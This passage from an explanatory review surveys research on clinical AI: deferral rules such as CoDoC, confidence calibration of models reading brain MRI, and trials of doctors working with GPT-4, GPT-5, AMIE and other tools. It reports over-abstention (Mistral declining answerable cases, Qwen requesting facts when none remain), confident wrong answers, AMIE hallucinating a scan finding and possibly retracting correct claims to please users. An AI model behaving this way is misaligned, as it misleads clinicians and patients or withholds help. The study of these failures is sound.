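The 5% figure is calculated by counting every reviewed patient as correct. About 9% of the unreviewed patients still had at least one error. Past verdicts worked well partly because the errors clustered. Changes involving transplants made up 9% of the decisions but 34% of the errors. Sorting records is also easier to check than choosing a treatment, because clinicians may never learn whether the model or the doctor was right about a treatment.

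### CoDoC and the limits of complementarity

Much of the work on deferral in medical imaging builds on CoDoC, a system from Google researchers. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) first described it as a preprint, and *Nature Medicine* published the study in 2023. CoDoC leaves the diagnostic AI unchanged and learns only when to use it. For each past case, it needs the AI's confidence score, the doctor's opinion and the confirmed diagnosis. It estimates whether the AI or the doctor was more often right at each score, and defers to the doctor in the ranges where the doctor was, instead of assuming that a doctor will do better whenever the AI is unsure.

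On British mammograms, CoDoC matched the usual two readers at detecting cancer, with 25% fewer false positives and 66% less work for radiologists. The team also tested it on chest X-rays from Bangladesh, with five commercial products that select people for a tuberculosis test. CoDoC reduced false positives by 5–15% for three of the products but didn't help the two most accurate ones.

To find out why, the researchers let CoDoC use up to ten separate ranges of scores and trained it on the same cases they tested it on. Even with this unfair advantage, it could hardly improve on the two best products. Those products were so much more accurate than the radiologists that their scores could not be used to pick out a useful group of cases in which the radiologists did better. This supports the optimists' view that doctors may have less to add as models improve. But the radiologists in this comparison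 were reading X-rays, and a doctor at the bedside can learn things that no image shows.

*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* applies the same approach to liver scarring. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, the advanced stage, and the model was better at diagnosing early scarring. Dividing the cases between them reduced the need for radiologist assessment by 74–92%.

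CoDoC's results come from simulations with existing records, and Google DeepMind (2023) described the setting as "hypothetical". The simulations used opinions that doctors had already given, so they couldn't show the change in behaviour that Jabbour and colleagues later found.

### Confident errors on brain scans

CoDoC used AI systems built for one imaging task. Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Answer or Defer?*, tested whether the stated confidence of more general models could also be used to decide which cases to hand to a doctor. They gave eight freely downloadable models 3,888 MRI images of the brain, from patients treated for glioma (a type of brain tumour) and from healthy volunteers. They asked each model whether the image showed a tumour or gross abnormality, and how confident it was on a scale from 0 to 100.

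The researchers then used the correct answers to check every possible threshold. On the glioma patients' images, no threshold got the error rate among any model's kept answers down to 5% or less. When the allowed error rate was 10%, Google's Gemma-4-12B could keep its answers for 24% of the images, and the other models could keep theirs for at most 2.5%.

Gemma-4-12B's confidence depended on which answer it gave, not on whether the answer was right. It averaged 97% for both correct and incorrect reports of a tumour, and about 90% for both correct and incorrect reports of no tumour. Recalibration, which adjusts the scores to match actual accuracy, wouldn't help separate the wrong answers from the right ones, because it would leave the images in the same order of confidence.

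These models are much smaller than the leading ones, and they saw single images instead of whole scans. The answer key also came from outlines that experts drew using several types of image, so some of the "errors" may have been reasonable readings. But when the team repeated the test for four models on large lesions and images far from any outlined area, none met the 5% target.

### New patients

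About 70% of the glioma patients' images showed a tumour or the effects of treatment, and 17% of Gemma-4-12B's positive answers were wrong. Suppose a clinic used the model on 1,000 images, of which only 100 were abnormal. With the same error rates on abnormal and normal images, it would correctly flag about 62 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 268 of the other 900, so 81% of its positive answers would be wrong. Its confidence scores might still be just as high. A confidence threshold that works in a cancer centre could therefore fail in a general practice.

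Retuning the rule on local patients can help. Dvijotham and colleagues applied a mammography system to an American population that was not in its training data, and its accuracy fell. After they retuned CoDoC with 8,783 local cases, the AI and radiologists together did better than either alone. But those cases included only 139 cancers, and a small hospital would take years to collect that many.

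Even a local test can miss problems with rare illnesses. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites research in which calibration looked good overall but was poor for under-represented conditions, so abstention harmed patients who had them.

### Omissions

If a model's plan treats Mrs Keller only for COPD, the model could assign high confidence to every line, and each line could be sound advice for a COPD flare-up. The missing CT scan would get no confidence score because it isn't in the plan. Most of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions, so a rule that flags only doubtful statements could miss most of the dangerous errors.

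The closest parallel in the MRI study is a missed lesion. The models detected only 3–46% of the smallest lesions. One model, Qwen3.6-27B, was nearly twice as likely to detect the largest lesions as the smallest, but its average confidence was 96% for the largest and 95% for the smallest. A doctor relying on its confidence would have had almost no warning that it was more likely to miss the smallest lesions.

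A hospital could have the system score possibilities it might otherwise omit, for example by always asking whether a breathless patient might have a clot. Conformal prediction does this for diagnoses by scoring every option on a fixed list. Treatment plans usually have no such list, and NOHARM had to build one for every case.

Checks that don't depend on confidence can also help. The orthopaedic system in *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) defers if its confidence is low, if the patient's symptoms don't support the diagnosis, or if the language of the notes makes a mistake more likely. The symptom check could catch a confident error, but only if someone has recorded the symptom that contradicts it.

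A mistaken early answer can also distort later scores. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) asked models to estimate repeatedly whether intensive-care patients would soon need a ventilator. Showing a model its previous estimate made the next one worse more often than better. With the patient's current data unchanged, raising the previous estimate from 10% to 90% raised the new one by 26 percentage points. A model that dismissed Mrs Keller's embolism on the first day might therefore keep its estimate too low on the second, even as her condition worsened.

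### Letting the model decide

A hospital could also let the model choose whether to answer, instead of using a threshold. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) tested this with psychiatric cases, some of which experts had judged to contain too little evidence for a diagnosis. Most models diagnosed more than 60% of those cases, although their instructions allowed them to abstain. Mistral-3.1-24B was more cautious, but it also abstained on nearly 60% of the cases that did contain enough evidence.

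In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) added the option of asking for one more fact. They made four versions of each of 50 synthetic cases, revealing 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the evidence, and gave all 200 to GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen 3.8 27B. In 137 of the 200, at least two models chose different actions. Even with all the evidence, they disagreed in 37 of 50 cases, and Qwen asked for another fact in half of them when there was none left to reveal. The number of patients who reach a doctor could therefore depend heavily on which model a hospital buys.

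Yang and Wu also compared this arrangement with one in which Qwen could only answer or abstain. The extra option prevented 14 of its 32 wrong diagnoses but lost 43 of its 105 correct ones, and the overall rate of wrong diagnoses didn't change significantly. The cases had no answer key for when to defer, so the study can't show which model was best at choosing which cases to defer. They ran GPT-5.6 Terra with its reasoning switched off, so it might behave differently in normal use.

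### Newer models and calibration

Rabanser and colleagues found that AI agents have become better calibrated, but no better at singling out wrong answers on general tasks. The medical evidence is similar, but there is less of it. Machcha and colleagues found that larger models were little better at abstaining than smaller ones. Zeng and Zhang found that larger models depended less on their earlier estimates in two model families, but more in a third.

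The MRI study included two models that reason before they answer, and neither could keep any images at the 5% target. At a 20% target, one of them, Qwen3.6-27B, could keep 58% of the images, more than any other model. But its positive answers were already right 79.8% of the time, so filtering by confidence had to remove only a few errors to reach the target.

These medical tests compare models of different sizes and types, mostly small ones, and don't track the leading general-purpose models across generations, so they can't rule out that those models have become better at recognising their own errors. Greater accuracy would also make a deferral rule harder to test. If a model is right 99% of the time, a hospital that checks 1,000 of its answers will find only about ten errors, too few to show reliably whether the model was less sure when it was wrong.

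## Do doctors with the model do better than either alone?

A deferral rule sends each case to either the doctor or the system. Many hospitals have taken the simpler approach of giving doctors a chatbot to consult, often with little or no training in how to use it. They hope the doctor and the model will catch each other's mistakes and so do better together than either would alone.

To test this, researchers randomly assign doctors to work with or without a model and, ideally, run the model by itself on the same cases. The three scores show how much of the model's lead over unassisted doctors reaches the doctors who use it:

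share of the lead that reaches doctors = (score with the model − score without it) ÷ (model's own score − score without it)

A share above 100% means the pair scored higher than the model alone, and a share close to zero means the doctors gained almost nothing from a model that outscores them.

### Two trials of GPT-4

For *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 American physicians in late 2023, about half of them still in training. Half of the 50 could use GPT-4 through ChatGPT Plus as well as their usual reference sources, and the others had only the reference sources. Each had an hour for up to six cases, the same unreleased ones that Brodeur and colleagues later gave to o1-preview. For every case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps.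 Graders scored each part without knowing which group the doctor was in.

Doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% when the researchers gave it the cases with a carefully written instruction. Giving doctors GPT-4 therefore closed only about 11% of the 18-point gap between doctors without it and the model alone.

This trial is too small to show that GPT-4 doesn't help doctors diagnose, though people often cite it as proof. After adjustment, doctors with GPT-4 scored 2 percentage points higher than those without it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 4 points lower to 8 points higher. The data are compatible with a small loss, no effect or a gain of 8 points, which would recover nearly a third of the points that unassisted doctors missed. To show that two methods are equivalent, researchers choose in advance the largest difference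 they would consider unimportant, and the whole interval has to fall within that margin, for example between −3 and 3 points. Goh and colleagues planned the trial to detect a difference of 8 points, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit.

The 92% is uncertain too, because it comes from three runs on six cases. After adjustment, GPT-4 scored 16 points higher than doctors working without it, with an interval from 2 to 30.

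Andrew Parsons, one of the researchers, said in UVA Health's *Does AI Improve Doctors’ Diagnoses?* that adding a physician "actually reduced diagnostic accuracy though improved efficiency". The claim about accuracy is true only in comparison with GPT-4 alone. The claim about efficiency goes beyond the data. Doctors with GPT-4 were 82 seconds faster per case than those without it after adjustment, but the confidence interval ran from 195 seconds faster to 31 seconds slower.

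A companion trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, tested treatment planning between November 2023 and April 2024. Ninety-two physicians answered open-ended questions about five cases, again with or without GPT-4, and an expert panel had agreed on the scoring. According to Barone and colleagues, the doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval, 2.7 to 10.2) and spent about two minutes longer on each case. The trial can't show whether they spent the extra time thinking through the plan or checking the model's answers.

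The two trials' intervals overlap widely, and a true gain of about five points would fit both, so the results don't establish that GPT-4 helped with treatment but not with diagnosis. The trials also used different scoring, so a point in one isn't worth exactly a point in the other.

In the treatment-planning experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, GPT-4 alone scored only eight points higher than unassisted doctors. If that experiment reused the trial's five cases, as the matching designs suggest, the assisted doctors' gain in the trial amounted to most of that difference.

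### A hundred doctors and GPT-5.4

The newest large trial is part of NOHARM. In April 2026, Wu and colleagues had 101 fully qualified American generalists, about half of them at academic medical centres, write treatment plans for cases from the benchmark. Each doctor wrote six plans, two under each of three conditions. In this crossover design, the same doctors work with and without AI, so differences in skill between them matter less.

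In the first condition, doctors could use internet searches and reference works but no AI tools. In the second, they had a chat window with GPT-5.4, which was then the strongest model on these cases when told to write a complete but concise plan. In the third, they could use anything they liked, including ChatGPT or a specialised clinical tool. The researchers varied the order of the conditions and scored all 606 plans with the same software and expert ratings used for the models.

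Doctors scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI. Wu and colleagues call the gains modest, and the assisted doctors still scored below the leading models alone.

The comparison by assigned condition includes doctors who had access to AI but didn't use it. AI was allowed for 404 plans, but doctors messaged the study's assistant for only 222, and those messages came from 72 of the 101 doctors. Others may have used outside tools when they could. If a tool raised scores by six points when doctors used it, but they used it for only half of the plans, the average gain would be three points.

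The gap between doctors with and without AI was larger when the researchers grouped the plans by whether doctors had actually used it. They treat this analysis as exploratory because doctors chose when to use the tool. Those who used it may have been more careful to begin with, or may have turned to it for particular kinds of case. Comparing doctors by assigned condition is a more reliable way to estimate the effect of access.

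The chat transcripts contain many sound recommendations that doctors left out of their plans. Doctors also included needed actions that GPT-5.4 hadn't suggested. When Wu and colleagues added every suggestion the model made in a doctor's chat to that doctor's own plan, the combined plan scored higher than either the original plan or the suggestions alone.

### Kidney specialists and a fixed suggestion

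*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, June 2026) shows in more detail how doctors respond to advice. The trial recruited 97 doctors from nine countries. Most were French, and three-quarters were kidney specialists. It offered each doctor ten complex cases that combined text with other kinds of data. Doctors in the AI group first gave their own diagnoses, then saw a suggestion that GPT-5 had written in advance and could revise their answer. The control group answered without AI.

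The correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 57.5% of answers with GPT-5 and 37.2% without it. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%, so using it closed about half the gap between the doctors and the model, a much larger share than in the GPT-4 trial by Goh and colleagues. The nephrology results came out a month before Sánchez (2026) began his literature search, but his *Augmentation or erosion?* still describes the GPT-4 trial as the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning.

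In 178 answers, the doctor's first attempt was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right. After seeing the suggestion, the doctors corrected 85 of these answers and left 93 wrong. Only one of 69 correct first answers became wrong after the doctor saw a wrong suggestion. But those 69 appear to be nearly all of the group's correct first answers, including many where the suggestion was also right, so the figure is weak evidence of how well doctors resist bad advice.

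Doctors in the AI group went from 25.4% of answers correct before they saw any suggestion to 57.5% afterwards, but this rise probably exaggerates what GPT-5 added. Their starting score was well below the control group's 37.2%. They may have been slightly weaker by chance, or may have made less effort because they knew help was coming. Comparing the AI group with the control group is fairer than measuring the rise within the AI group.

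Even that comparison may favour GPT-5, because the control group had no other source of help. In practice, a kidney specialist with a puzzling patient can search the literature or ask a colleague. Participation was also voluntary and unpaid, and the average doctor answered fewer than six of the ten cases. The results were similar, if anything stronger, among doctors who completed all ten.

### Heart patients at Stanford

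*A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O’Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 107 consecutive patients referred to a Stanford clinic for inherited heart disease, instead of written test cases. Two of nine general cardiologists assessed each patient, and one of the two, chosen at random, could read an assessment by AMIE and ask AMIE questions in a chat window. This version of AMIE ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older and smaller model than those in the other 2026 trials, and used web search and several rounds of self-criticism.

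Three specialists in inherited heart disease compared assessments made with and without AMIE, not knowing which was which. They preferred the assisted assessment in 46.7% of cases and the unassisted one in 32.7%, and called the rest a tie.

| Specialists' judgment of the assessments | Cardiologist alone | Cardiologist with AMIE |
|---|---|---|
| Contained a clinically significant error | 24.3% | 13.1% |
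| Omitted important content | 37.4% | 17.8% |

The fall in omissions matters most here, because NOHARM found that omissions were the most common kind of severe error. A generalist who sees few patients with inherited heart disease may not think of a particular test, and a prepared assessment can remind her of it. However, the specialists criticised some assisted plans for excessive detail and too many proposed tests. O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that AMIE reduced inappropriate extra content, but their results show no significant difference.

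The cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations, meaning false statements that could affect care, in seven of AMIE's 107 assessments (6.5%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 13%. In one case, AMIE described an abnormality in the muscle of the heart's main pumping chamber that wasn't in the scan report. AMIE corrected the error when the cardiologist asked about it.

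O'Sullivan and colleagues say that cardiologists usually identified the hallucinations. But the 6.5% figure includes only hallucinations the cardiologists noticed, so it can't show how many they missed. AMIE's retractions are also only partly reassuring, because a system that tends to agree with its users might retract correct claims too.

Some of AMIE's errors came from missing facts. It had no dates for the scans, so when two measurements of one patient's heart function disagreed, it concluded that one must be wrong. The cardiologist checked the chart and found that both were right, because the patient had received treatment between the two scans.

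In the trial, these cardiologists wrote better assessments with AMIE than without it. The trial doesn't show whether cardiologists using AMIE did better than AMIE alone, because the specialists didn't grade AMIE's assessments separately. The assessments were retrospective and didn't affect any patient's care, and all the specialists worked at the clinic where the team had developed AMIE's instructions.

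### A certified product that knew no more than the doctors

In September 2026, health news sites reported that certified diagnostic software made doctors faster but no more accurate. They were covering a preprint by Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues that has not been peer reviewed. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), 82 physicians in Germany and Norway worked through three published cases of rheumatic disease. Half used Prof. Valmed, a language-model product that received a European safety mark in March 2025. The others could use any resource except language models, according to a copy of the trial's registration on Syfrah.

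Doctors with Prof. Valmed ranked the correct diagnosis first in 33.3% of their answers, compared with 35.0% for the control group. They took an average of 94 seconds per case, while the control group took 206.

Both groups had also answered without help first. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with the software and from 23.3% to 35.0% with ordinary resources. Without a control group, the software would have appeared to raise accuracy by 11 points, even though ordinary resources raised it just as much. The nephrology trial might likewise have shown a smaller benefit if its control group had been allowed to consult references.

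The software alone also ranked the correct diagnosis first in 33.3% of its answers. Unlike GPT-5 in the nephrology trial, it had no advantage in accuracy over the doctors that could improve their answers.

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Share of the lead that reached doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (GPT-4) | 74% | 76% | 92% | about 11% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues (GPT-5) | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | about 51% |
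| Rheumatology (Prof. Valmed) | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% | no lead |

The three trials measured different things, so only comparisons within a row are fair. The last row also uses just three cases, and a system that always solved one and always failed the other two would score 33.3%. Different cases might have put the software far ahead or far behind.

Still, the rheumatology result supports part of the optimists' argument. Training and better screen design cannot help doctors gain from advice that is no better than their own, so a more accurate model would have been the first thing to try in a trial like this.

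The doctors' confidence rose faster than their accuracy. With Prof. Valmed, they reported 57% confidence on average but were right a third of the time. The control group was overconfident too, so the software can't be the only cause.

### The average across 42 studies

Another preprint behind the September reports, by Tretow, Ergon and colleagues, is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. The first version, *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Feuerriegel, 2025), covered 15 studies up to June 2025, with 498 physicians. The update covers 42 studies up to June 2026, according to Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026).

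Studies score doctors on different scales, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' *g*, which is roughly:

*g* = (average with the model − average without it) ÷ standard deviation of individual scores

The pooled *g* was 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.27). If scores follow a bell curve, an average doctor with a model does as well as a doctor at about the 59th percentile without one. With the standard deviation of 16.2 points that Goh and colleagues assumed when they planned their trial, a *g* of 0.22 would be a gain of about 3.6 points.

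The study's result of 2 points, with an interval from −4 to 8, is compatible with the average benefit across studies. Detecting a gain of 3.6 points as reliably as one of 8 would have required about five times as many doctors, or roughly 250.

The earlier version found a *g* of 0.20, so the estimate hardly changed after a year of newer models. Because the update still includes the older studies, the small change could mean that newer models don't help doctors much more than older ones did, or that studies of the newer models are slow to be published.

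The average also combines results that differed widely between specialties and models. Most of the studies were preprints or took place in simulated settings, so a hospital can't use the average to predict how much its own doctors would gain.

In *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2025), a small group of medical students with a language model did outperform both the model alone and students with conventional resources. They also took longer, an average of 505 seconds per case against 287 for the control group. Perhaps they used the time to check the model's ideas against the facts, while the doctors with Prof. Valmed answered in a minute and a half. This is only a guess, since the two studies used different tools.

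### Why doctors gain less than the model could give them

In NOHARM, doctors who consulted GPT-5.4 sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and the most anyone sent was nine. Such light use could explain the result above, but the number of messages had almost no relation to the quality of the plan (a correlation of −0.08, where 0 means none). Longer conversations could still help, because doctors may write more messages when a case is hard, which would hide any benefit.

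Lack of use can't explain the GPT-4 result. Goh and colleagues recovered chat transcripts for 22 of the 25 doctors with access, and all 22 had used the model.

Goh and colleagues suggested that another cause was the doctors' poor questions. The researchers' own instruction was detailed, while the doctors had no training in writing one. The original trial didn't test this explanation, but another team found it plausible enough to build a trial around it, *From Tool to Teammate*. Barone and colleagues describe a later analysis of doctors' chat logs. Some doctors pasted in the whole case, while others copied selected parts, wrote their own summary or typed short searches. None of these approaches was associated with higher scores.

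The nephrology trial comes closer to ruling out bad questions as the explanation, at least for its own cases. Every doctor in the AI group saw a ready-made suggestion, so bad questions couldn't have affected it, but the doctors still left more than half of the correctable errors in place. In NOHARM, too, doctors left out good suggestions they had already obtained. Better questions might have produced more good suggestions, but they couldn't have made doctors accept the ones they had.

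One possible reason doctors turn down good advice is anchoring, the tendency to stay with a first impression. A doctor who has decided that Mrs Keller has a COPD flare-up may find reasons to dismiss the model's suggestion of an embolism. The nephrology trial had doctors commit to an answer before they saw the suggestion, which might encourage anchoring.

But the trial measured only whether doctors changed their minds, not why. They revised their diagnoses in 47.4% of answers, so they weren't simply stubborn. Some may have considered the right diagnosis but been unable to tell that it was better than their own, and others may have distrusted the software. To isolate anchoring, researchers would have to vary whether doctors see the suggestion before or after forming their own opinion.

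Distrust may also be reasonable. A doctor who always accepted GPT-5's suggestions in the nephrology trial would have been right about 77% of the time, while one who always accepted Prof. Valmed's first choice in the rheumatology trial would have been right a third of the time, no better than a doctor with a search engine. Doctors have little basis for deciding how much weight to give a tool unless they know how accurate it is on similar cases.

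Wu and colleagues point out that a generalist may not think it necessary to write down routine counselling and follow-up, so some of the omissions in NOHARM may not have been refusals. If this explains many of the missing items, the doctors' care would have been better than their written plans, and they would have lost less by ignoring the model than the scores suggest.

### Three readings of the combined plan

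NOHARM's finding about combined plans is the best evidence that doctors and models can each contribute something the other lacks. An invented example shows how a combined plan can score higher than either plan alone. It again uses the four actions Mrs Keller needed, with NOHARM's weights of 24 for the CT scan, 8 for the medicines review, and 1 each for the follow-up appointment and the exercise advice.

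| Plan | Needed actions included | Inappropriate action | Score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Medicines review, follow-up | None | 42% |
| Model | CT scan, exercise advice | One moderately harmful drug | 75% |
| Combined | All four | The same drug | 89% |

The combined plan scores higher because the doctor and the model each include items the other missed, and these outweigh the harmful drug that the plan still contains. A doctor who accepted the scan and rejected the drug would score 100%, so accepting every suggestion is worse than good judgment, though it might be better than what doctors do now.

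The finding gives two reasons to organise care around imperfect models. The doctors' plans included needed actions that GPT-5.4 hadn't suggested, which would have been missed without the doctors. The doctors also had better advice than they used, so a hospital that buys a stronger model without changing how doctors work with it may see little benefit. Doctors could contribute more with real patients, whom they can examine, than they did in the trial.

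An optimist can point out that assisted doctors scored lower than leading models alone, and that nobody has shown that real doctors can produce the combined plan. As models improve, they should omit less of what doctors now add, so the combined plan's advantage over the model could disappear. Repeating the comparison with a newer model than GPT-5.4, which is no longer OpenAI's strongest, would test this prediction directly.

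Wu and colleagues also compared the combined plan with GPT-5.4 "as used", meaning its replies to the doctors' own messages. A doctor who asked only about a drug dose got only that answer, so these replies were easier to beat than a full plan that GPT-5.4 writes on request. The experts also rated harm to the patient but not cost, so they didn't mark the combined plan down for extra tests that were expensive but harmless.

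Here, the doctor's and the model's separate attempts at the same case together contained more of what the patient needed than either did alone. This is a problem for people who would hand whole tasks to the model, because dividing the work that way keeps the two from working on the same decision. They can reply that a hospital has to choose between arrangements that exist. If assisted doctors leave out good suggestions and the model alone scores higher, then involving the doctor makes the results worse on cases like these. That reply holds only for written cases, where the doctor has no facts that the model lacks.

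The combined plan also doesn't require a doctor to decide which suggestions to accept. Software could show the two plans side by side and ask the doctor to give a reason for leaving out any of the model's suggestions. In Mrs Keller's case, the doctor would have to explain why she hadn't ordered a CT scan, so she couldn't leave it out just because she didn't think of it. But she would also have to read and answer every poor suggestion, and on a busy shift she might start accepting them to save time.

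## Do doctors catch the model's mistakes?

Having a person review a model's output protects patients only if that person notices when the model is wrong. AHRQ, the US government agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that people don't always review what an AI system writes effectively or consistently. Average scores can't show whether reviewers catch mistakes, because a gain from good advice can hide a loss from bad advice. Researchers therefore look separately at the cases in which the advice was wrong.

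### Errors planted on purpose

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test. It studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to question them and how to judge their answers. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary references. Half of the physicians received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

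Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given some flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8 to 20). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other group.

The 76.1% is an average over three sound cases and three sabotaged ones. If physicians did as well on the sound cases as the control group did, they reached the correct diagnosis despite the bad advice in about 62% of the sabotaged ones (2 × 76.1 − 90.5).

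That 62% probably overstates how well doctors catch the model's mistakes. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of the correct answers came from doctors who never saw the bad advice. The error rate was also unrealistically high. Doctors who find a serious mistake in every second case have good reason to become suspicious, but they may stop looking if they find one only in every fiftieth.

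The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. Other experiments suggest it can be. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy to well below what they achieved unaided. Jabbour and colleagues also found that clinicians made worse treatment decisions for patients with respiratory failure when they saw mostly wrong ratings.

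### A copilot's own errors

Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones a system makes by itself. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) studied a system's own errors. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, played by GPT-4o and based on 40 difficult cases. In 140 consultations, chosen at random, the doctor could watch a diagnostic assistant update its list of likely illnesses during the conversation. In the other 120, the assistant ran hidden from the doctor.

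The hidden assistant shows how often doctors make the same mistake as the system without having seen its answer.

| Assistant's main suggestion | Could the doctor see it? | Doctor's first diagnosis matched it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Yes | 29 of 51 (57%) |
| Wrong | No | 19 of 47 (40%) |
| Right | Yes | 73 of 89 (82%) |
| Right | No | 47 of 73 (64%) |

Doctors who saw a wrong suggestion agreed with it 57% of the time, but that figure overstates automation bias, because doctors who couldn't see the suggestion made the same mistake 40% of the time. After adjustment, the difference was 17 points, with an interval from −3 to 37, so it could be due to chance. Doctors often get the same cases wrong as the model, so they catch fewer of its mistakes than their average accuracy would suggest.

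The totals also give a rough estimate of how often the doctors were right when the assistant was wrong. With the assistant visible, the doctors' first diagnosis was right in 79 consultations. If those include all 73 in which it matched a correct suggestion from the assistant, the doctors were right in only six of the 51 consultations (12%) in which the assistant was wrong. The same calculation for the doctors who couldn't see the assistant gives 14 of 47 (30%). These numbers are small and depend on how the judges decided whether two diagnoses matched.

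Seeing the assistant's output made doctors more likely to include the right illness in their top three. The benefit appeared in the harder cases, while in the easiest quarter doctors did about eight points worse with the assistant. Cusacovich and colleagues treat this pattern as exploratory because they measured difficulty by how well the unassisted doctors had done. If those doctors happened to be lucky on a case, it would count as easy, and the assisted doctors would then seem to do worse on it.

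The doctors could not consult reference works or colleagues. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, which are now old models. The researchers' affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

### Experience, and what the system leaves out

Experienced doctors are better at resisting bad advice, but they don't resist it completely. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 20% correctly, moderately experienced ones 25% and the most experienced 46%.

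In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

An AI system can also mislead doctors by failing to mark a problem. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. Sánchez treats this as a preliminary signal because the study was small and the researchers had deliberately filled the test with errors. The effect would matter a great deal if doctors respond to treatment plans in the same way, because most of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions.

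The most encouraging figure comes from a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, cited in *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious-disease medicine. Clinicians rejected about three-quarters of the false labels, but 10% of cases led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and anticoagulants. Clinicians may have caught most of the errors because a trained doctor can check an electrocardiogram in seconds, whereas checking a treatment plan can take as long as writing one.

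### When a review lowers the error rate

A reviewer can do two things to a model's answers, correct a wrong one or spoil a right one. Suppose the model errs at rate *e*, the reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors, and she spoils a share *r* of its correct answers. The errors that reach patients are the ones she fails to correct plus the ones she introduces:

final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*r*

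A doctor can spoil the model's correct diagnosis by changing it to a wrong one, or by starting with a wrong diagnosis and keeping it after reading the model's. Many of the doctors in the nephrology trial kept their wrong diagnosis in this way.

The same reviewer can lower a weaker model's error rate but raise a better model's, because the better model leaves her fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to spoil. Suppose, purely for illustration, that she corrects half of a model's errors and spoils 2% of its correct answers. If the model errs in 10% of 1,000 cases, she corrects 50 errors and adds 18, so the error rate falls to 6.8%. If it errs in 3%, she corrects 15 errors and adds about 19, so the rate rises to 3.4%.

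Review lowers the error rate if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*r*, which rearranges to:

*e* > *r* ÷ (*r* + *c*)

With the illustrative figures, the break-even point is a model error rate of 3.8%. We can estimate rough values for *c* and *r* from the experiments, using each doctor's first or only diagnosis.

| Source of the figures | Errors corrected (*c*) | Right answers spoiled (*r*) | Review helps if the model errs in more than |
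|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 50% | 2% | 3.8% of cases |
| Qazi and colleagues | 62% | 10% | 13% |
| Mammograms, most experienced readers | 46% | 18% | 28% |
| Mammograms, inexperienced readers | 20% | 20% | 51% |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 12% | 18% | 60% |

It would be a mistake to take the table literally and rule out human review for almost any good model, because the researchers mostly chose hard cases or unusually misleading advice, and nobody's health depended on the answers. The doctors were also making their own diagnoses, and some ignored the system they could consult. A doctor who only approves or rejects a finished plan may spoil far fewer correct answers, especially in routine work. If she spoiled one in 1,000 correct answers and still corrected half of the errors, review would help whenever the model erred in more than 0.2% of cases.

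For a very accurate model, the spoiling rate matters as much as the errors caught. If the model is wrong in 1% of cases and the reviewer corrects half of its errors, her review lowers overall accuracy if she spoils more than about one correct answer in 200. A hospital would need to know *c* and *r* for the rare, serious errors of a current model in routine care, but none of these experiments measured them.

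The formula also counts every error equally. In the 3% example, review would still be worth having if the average error it corrected did at least 1.3 times as much harm as the average error it introduced (19.4 ÷ 15). A reviewer could easily meet that condition if they caught missed embolisms but sometimes ordered an unnecessary scan, but would not if they caught missing follow-up appointments and delayed urgent treatment.

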